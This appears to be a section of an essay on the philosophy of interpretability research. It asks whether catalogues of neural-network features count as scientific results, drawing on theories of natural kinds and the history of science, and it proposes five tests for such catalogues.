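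Olah and colleagues argue for patience by pointing out that scientists made little use of the microscope for around fifty years, until Robert Hooke published his drawings of what he had seen through one. Anyone who demanded practical benefits in the first decade would have given up on it. But this is one success chosen in hindsight, and many other instruments were presumably neglected for good reason. A catalogue may also have much less time to become useful, because companies replace their models every few months, while the cells that microscopes reveal have stayed the same.

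Whether a catalogue is useful is also a separate question from whether it is true. Raising a latent might make a model behave better even if the latent's label is wrong, and a correct label might never help anyone. Olah and colleagues complain that researchers too often ask whether an interpretability method is useful and too seldom whether it produces true statements. A catalogue can count as a result only if its statements are true, however useful it is.

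### Whether the categories are real

Philosophers call a category a natural kind if it reflects a real division in the world. *Natural Kinds*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, contrasts "dog" and "water" with "round and green things". We can predict a lot about an animal's body and behaviour once we know it is a dog, but almost nothing else about a thing from knowing that it is round and green.

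Philosophers disagree about what makes a kind natural. Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* presents three views, each with an example that suits it:

| View | What makes a kind natural | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Essentialism | All members share an essential property | Chemical elements |
| Property clusters | Certain properties tend to occur together | Biological species |
| Promiscuous realism | There are many real ways to divide things, and the best one depends on the purpose | Psychiatric categories |

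The theory of atomic features comes closest to viewing features the way we view chemical elements. Peng and colleagues compare atomic features to concepts that have a word in nearly every human language, such as "river", "red" and "knee". But they acknowledge that their uniqueness proof doesn't show that atomic features exist, because it assumes that activations are sums of them.

Leask and colleagues' example of a blue square suggests something more like promiscuous realism, because whether the square should have one latent or two may depend on what a researcher wants to know.

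The idea of property clusters is easier to test. In Richard Boyd's version, which is the best known, some mechanism keeps the properties together. Slater (2015), in *Natural Kindness*, drops this condition and requires only that the cluster is stable. Slater's version is easier to apply to networks, because nobody knows what mechanism would hold a feature's properties together.

Suppose a latent is active on texts about bridges. If it belongs to a natural kind in Slater's sense, a researcher should be able to infer other things from this, for instance that raising its activation makes the model mention bridges and that it is also active on descriptions of bridges that don't use the word. If none of these inferences holds, "active on these texts" is a category like "round and green things".

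A catalogue should not need proof that every category in it is real to count as a result. Ampère and Faraday would both have failed that test, since they described the same effects with incompatible concepts. Ereshefsky and Reydon (2015) argue that theories of natural kinds should follow the classifications that work in successful sciences, and that scientists classify things for many different purposes. On this approach, researchers can judge a classification of features by how well it works, without first settling what a feature ultimately is.

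A catalogue can be a scientific result only if its classification makes claims that might be false. Leonelli (2012), in *Classificatory Theory in Data-Intensive Science*, gives the example of the Gene Ontology, a system of terms that biologists use to label data. It defines each term and connects it to others by relations such as "is a" and "part of". One entry states that cell development is part of cell differentiation. Leonelli argues that a classification can be a kind of theory because it makes claims like this one about cells. Users can look up the experiments behind an entry and decide whether they support it.

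Most feature catalogues don't connect their entries in this way, though doing so would at least make some errors visible. Suppose a catalogue stated that the category "the word *short*" falls within "words that start with S". Whenever the narrower latent was active, the broader one should be active too. In the Gemma Scope dictionary that Chanin and colleagues studied, it wasn't, so the relation between the words didn't hold between their latents.

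### Why a parts list doesn't explain a network

Sharkey and colleagues divide the study of a network into three steps: breaking it into components, describing what each component does, and testing the descriptions. They treat a description as a hypothesis until it has passed a test. A catalogue can therefore look like a finished investigation when its makers have completed only the first two steps.

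Some people hope that the catalogue would explain the network if it were complete. Their argument could run like this:

1. A network's behaviour depends entirely on its parts and how they interact.
2. A complete catalogue would list every part and what it responds to.
3. Therefore, a complete catalogue would explain the network's behaviour.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because the catalogue lists the parts but not how they interact. In a made-up example, two networks have the same latents, for smoke, heat and danger. Either smoke or heat activates the danger latent in network A, but both are needed in network B.

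| Text mentions | Danger latent in A | Danger latent in B |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke and heat | Active | Active |
| Neither | Inactive | Inactive |
| Smoke only | Active | Inactive |
| Heat only | Active | Inactive |

If every text in the collection mentions either both smoke and heat or neither, the two networks will have identical feature pages. Someone who had read every page still couldn't predict what either network would do with a text that mentions smoke but not heat.

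InceptionV1, for example, has neurons for dog heads facing left, neurons for dog heads facing right, and neurons that respond to both. Olah and colleagues found from the weights that the network has two separate pathways, one for each direction, which suppress each other over several layers before the network combines them. Someone who had only a list of the neurons might guess instead that the last group simply detects eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement.

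Sharkey and colleagues make the same criticism of sparse dictionaries in general. A dictionary describes the activations that a network's mechanisms work on, but not the mechanisms themselves, which are in the weights. Transcoders and attribution graphs supply some of the missing connections, so a catalogue that included these connections would avoid part of this criticism.

Existing dictionaries are also far from complete. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test in which researchers replaced some of GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million latents. GPT-4 then predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

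Even a complete list of a network's parts and connections would not be enough to understand it. Anyone who downloads an open model already has such a list, since the files contain every neuron and weight, but nobody thinks that having the files amounts to understanding the model. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding as being able to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve some other practical goal. A catalogue helps with this only if it organises the parts so that people can reason about them, and making it longer may make that harder.

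### Five tests for a catalogue

These arguments suggest five tests:

| Test | A catalogue passes if | It fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Entries can be wrong | Each label leads to expectations that someone can check | The labels fit almost any observation |
| Coverage is stated | Readers can see what its makers examined, left out and failed to label | It presents a selection as if it were the whole |
| Independent methods agree | Methods with different weaknesses support the same entries | All the evidence comes from one set of activations |
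| Others can reuse it | Outsiders have used it to answer a new question | Only its makers can use it |
| It permits new predictions | People can correctly predict things they couldn't predict before | They could predict them just as well without it |

**Entries should be specific enough to be proved wrong.** A label such as "various kinds of text" rules nothing out, so no evidence could count against it. Brachet made a specific claim, that DNA occurs only in the nucleus, so biologists could correct it when they found DNA in mitochondria, which lie outside the nucleus. A catalogue also needs a way to record such corrections, or readers will go on citing refuted entries.

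**Coverage is stated.** Feest and Devezer (2025), in *Toward a More Accurate Notion of Exploratory Research (And Why it Matters)*, argue that good exploration maps unknown territory in a planned and systematic way, and that calling work exploratory doesn't entitle researchers to report only the results they like. Selective reporting matters a great deal when there are many entries. If 5% of meaningless latents pass a test for meaning by chance, about 800 latents in a dictionary of 16,384 would pass even if none of them meant anything. Readers therefore can't judge a list of 800 successes without knowing how many latents the researchers tried.

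**Independent methods agree.** Any method can produce patterns that are artifacts of the method itself. Burian argues that scientists have better grounds for believing in an entity when they can detect it in several independent ways, as when François Jacob's genetics and Jacques Monod's biochemistry together led to the discovery of messenger RNA. If two methods each wrongly accept 20% of bad entries, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will accept only 4% of bad entries. If both methods use the same activations, their mistakes are probably related, and the second check adds much less. Retraining the dictionary with a new seed is a useful check, but it repeats the same method, so it should not be the only check.

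**Others can reuse the catalogue.** Its makers know what they meant by each entry and which oddities to ignore. When people without that knowledge try to use the catalogue, they show whether the written record is sufficient. They also bring different questions, which can expose mistakes the makers had no reason to look for. Reuse requires public files, but publishing them doesn't prove that anyone has used them. A better sign is a finding that other people made with the catalogue without needing the makers' help.

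**It permits new predictions.** This test separates understanding from description. The predictions should concern cases outside the catalogue's own examples, and researchers should write them down before checking. If someone who has only chatted with the model can predict its behaviour equally well, the catalogue has added nothing. This is probably the hardest test, and a catalogue can be a result without passing it. Brachet's maps were a real finding about where DNA and RNA are, even before anyone could use them to predict how a cell makes a protein.
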